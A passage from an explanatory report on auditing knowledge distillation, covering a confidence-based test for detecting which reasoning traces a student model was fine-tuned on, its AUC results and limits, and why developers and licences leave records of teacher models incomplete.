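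Here $E$ is the number of tokens with a probability below $\tau$. Zhang and colleagues used $M = 300$, $\tau = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. With these values, a token to which the student assigns 99% probability adds about 0.06 to the sum, and one at 50% adds about 0.66. A low score means the student answered with high confidence, which suggests that it trained on the question.

Qwen2.5 students were fine-tuned on three small datasets of reasoning traces, with a fifth of each held back for comparison. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen training question gets a lower score than a randomly chosen held-back question. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

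| Student | S1 | LIMO | S1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 0.855 | 0.694 | 0.617 |
| 14B | 0.870 | 0.671 | 0.562 |
| 32B | 0.918 | 0.728 | 0.649 |

Methods based on the question's text scored between 0.43 and 0.57, so examining the answers is an improvement. But the results vary greatly between datasets. S1 and S1.1 contain the same questions, but a Gemini model answered them in S1 and DeepSeek-R1 answered them in S1.1. The test works well on one dataset and poorly on the other, so its accuracy seems to depend on which model was the teacher, which is what an auditor would want to find out.

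Even in the best case, the test is weak evidence about whether a particular question was in the training data. For the 32B student trained on S1, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen questions caught 47% of the seen ones. If an auditor tested 10,000 questions, 100 of which were in the training data, the test would correctly flag 47 and wrongly flag 99, so about two-thirds of the flagged questions would be false alarms. The 1% rate is also rough, because the unseen questions were a fifth of S1's roughly 1,000, and 1% of those 200 is only two questions.

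The auditor also needs the student's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and some questions the student is known not to have seen, to set the threshold. The method worked better when the student made more passes through the data and worse when the learning rate was very low. It still beat the alternatives when the researchers paraphrased the questions. They don't intend it for pretraining data, where they report that it works less well, so it doesn't cover many of the undisclosed teachers whose outputs are in base models' training data.

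Most importantly, the test can detect questions the student was trained on, but it can't identify the teacher that answered them. A student might answer a familiar question just as confidently if a person or the student itself had written the training answer. Identifying the teacher takes a different test, such as the classifier in the preference-leakage study. That classifier had examples from students of all three candidate teachers, whereas an outsider may not know which candidates to include. Detection can give outsiders a reason to question a developer, but it can't replace a record of which models produced the training data.

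### Why records stay incomplete

Developers have reasons not to report their teacher models. Leading AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid using a model's outputs to build a competing model. Lambert says that some laboratories obtain reasoning traces by getting around the intended behaviour of a commercial model's interface. A developer that did this would admit it by filling in the record, so the most commercially sensitive teachers probably go unreported.

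Licences also affect researchers' choice of teacher, and therefore their results. The Olmo team wanted two public datasets in which Llama models had rewritten mathematical web pages, but Llama's outputs carry licence restrictions, so the team made its own versions with Qwen3. These worked about as well. The team also recreated a set of rewritten Python programs, but in a test with 5 billion tokens, the copy raised the score on a coding benchmark by only 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the original. A paper that reported only the final dataset would not show that a licence had influenced the choice of teacher.

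Commercial secrecy is the other obstacle. The European Commission limited what its template requires partly to protect trade secrets, such as a developer's exact mixture of data. Some information is lost, such as which version of a model was behind a service that the provider updates without notice, or the origin of a dataset that has been passed along several times. Researchers can avoid much of this loss by logging each call to a teacher as they make it.

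A complete record of which models produced the training data would not show what caused a gain. Readers could learn from it that QwQ-32B wrote 78% of a student's SFT data, but not how the student would have scored with another teacher or none. Finding that out takes another training run. The record shows which run to do, and open data makes it possible, whereas nobody outside the company could design the experiment for a model with secret data. At the training speed reported in *Olmo 3*, repeating midtraining for the 7-billion-parameter model without the text from other models would take about 3,300 GPU-hours, or roughly $6,500 at the paper's price of $2 an hour. The team would also have to replace more than half of the tokens beforehand and repeat post-training from the new base afterward.
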